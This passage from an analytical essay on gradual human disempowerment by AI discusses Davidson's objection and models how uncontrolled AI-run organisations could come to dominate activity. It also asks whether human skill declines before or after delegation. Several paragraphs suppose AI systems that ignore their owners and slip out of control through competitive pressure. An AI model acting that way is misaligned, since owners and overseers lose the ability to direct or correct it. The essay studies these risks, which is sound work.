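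EleutherAI's model has a different subject, so it neither supports nor undermines the claim about skill. Like the others, it describes a feedback loop in which a share of some activity reproduces itself and shifts conditions in its own favour. Any such loop produces an outcome that is hard to reverse if it is assumed to be strong enough, so the evidence has to come from measuring how strong the loop is.

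### Davidson's objection

Passing the tests above doesn't show that a model addresses the right question. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, objects to the structure of the disempowerment argument. He thinks gradual disempowerment either requires misaligned AI systems, meaning ones that pursue goals their owners don't want, or ends with power concentrated in the hands of a few people.

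If, for example, a company replaces all its staff with AI systems that do what the owners want, the workers' influence passes to the owners. Humanity as a whole has lost no influence, though its members are much less equal. If the owners have lost control too, the systems are doing something no owner asked for, which is misalignment. Inequality and misalignment are both familiar problems, so it isn't clear what the idea of gradual disempowerment adds.

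One reply is to accept the second half of the dilemma but deny that it is reassuring. If 1% of people own the AI-run organisations that carry out 90% of activity, the other 99% still count as disempowered. Spreading ownership would help in this case, but not if the systems ignored their owners. Neither the two-type model nor the skill models include owners, so they cannot be used to distinguish the two cases.

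A second reply draws on Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that owners can lose control even if every AI system follows instructions, because each company gives up oversight when its rivals do. A defender of Davidson can answer that owners with capable and loyal AI advisers would foresee this and negotiate a way to avoid it. That answer has some weight, but people have entered arms races knowing where they would lead.

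Adding owners to the model helps to locate the disagreement. Divide AI-run activity into organisations that answer to owners and organisations that answer to nobody, and let u be the second group's share. Suppose answering to owners costs an organisation d in growth each year, and that owners regain control of a fraction r of the uncontrolled activity each year. Then

du/dt = u[(1 − u)d − r]

If r is at least as large as d, the uncontrolled share falls to zero and Davidson's second case is the one to worry about. If r is smaller, the uncontrolled share settles at 1 − r/d, which is 80% when d is 10% and r is 2%. If no control is recovered, the share grows from 1% to 50% in 46 years when d is 10%, and in 460 years when d is 1%.

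The calculation doesn't refute Davidson, who could fairly call every uncontrolled organisation misaligned, but it shows that competition can make a rare failure common. The outcome depends on the competitive disadvantage of remaining answerable compared with the speed of regaining control. Work on aligning individual systems would reduce the number of initial failures but would not change d.

### Does capacity decline before or after delegation?

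Contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum have disputed whether people's capacity to run things declines before or after they delegate. The order matters for policy. If people delegate while they are still competent, they have time to change their minds. If competence declines first, delegation may be the only reasonable choice by the time anyone considers it, and a rule against delegation would leave the work undone.

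Both skill models assume that skill declines only after delegation. In the single-learner model, skill rises whenever p is zero, and in the population model everyone who works alone moves towards full skill. Once the loop is running, delegation and decline each cause more of the other, so data from the middle of the process would show the two moving together but not which came first.

Capacity can also decline before any delegation takes place, because people act on forecasts of it. A student who expects AI to do most translation may never study languages, and a firm that expects to automate its accounts may stop training accountants. Neither model includes expectations, but their effect is easy to add to the population model. Suppose people who work alone train only to 80% of full skill because they doubt that the skill will be worth having. With the main values and average skills, adoption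 then jumps when the benefit of AI reaches about 0.73, instead of about 0.92. The benefit at which people would return to working alone hardly changes, so early decline brings mass delegation forward without making it easier to undo.

If the decline comes afterwards, the two models differ on how long people can still reverse it. In the single-learner model with default values, complete delegation cuts a skill of 80% to 40% in 1.5 time units, and full-time practice takes 5.1 units to restore it, more than three times as long. In the population model with η at zero, restoring the skill takes about 1.6 times as long as losing it. A learner whose skill has reached exactly zero can never recover in the first model but recovers like anyone else in the second.

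Researchers could determine whether skill falls before or after delegation in particular occupations by testing people's unaided skill before they start using AI and at intervals afterwards. Huang and Vishnoi propose randomly assigning tasks to be done without AI, since the tasks people choose to do alone may not be typical. Frigerio and colleagues call for long-term records of AI use combined with unaided tests. A fall in skill among trainees who have not yet delegated anything would count against both models, and would be an early warning that neither model can provide.
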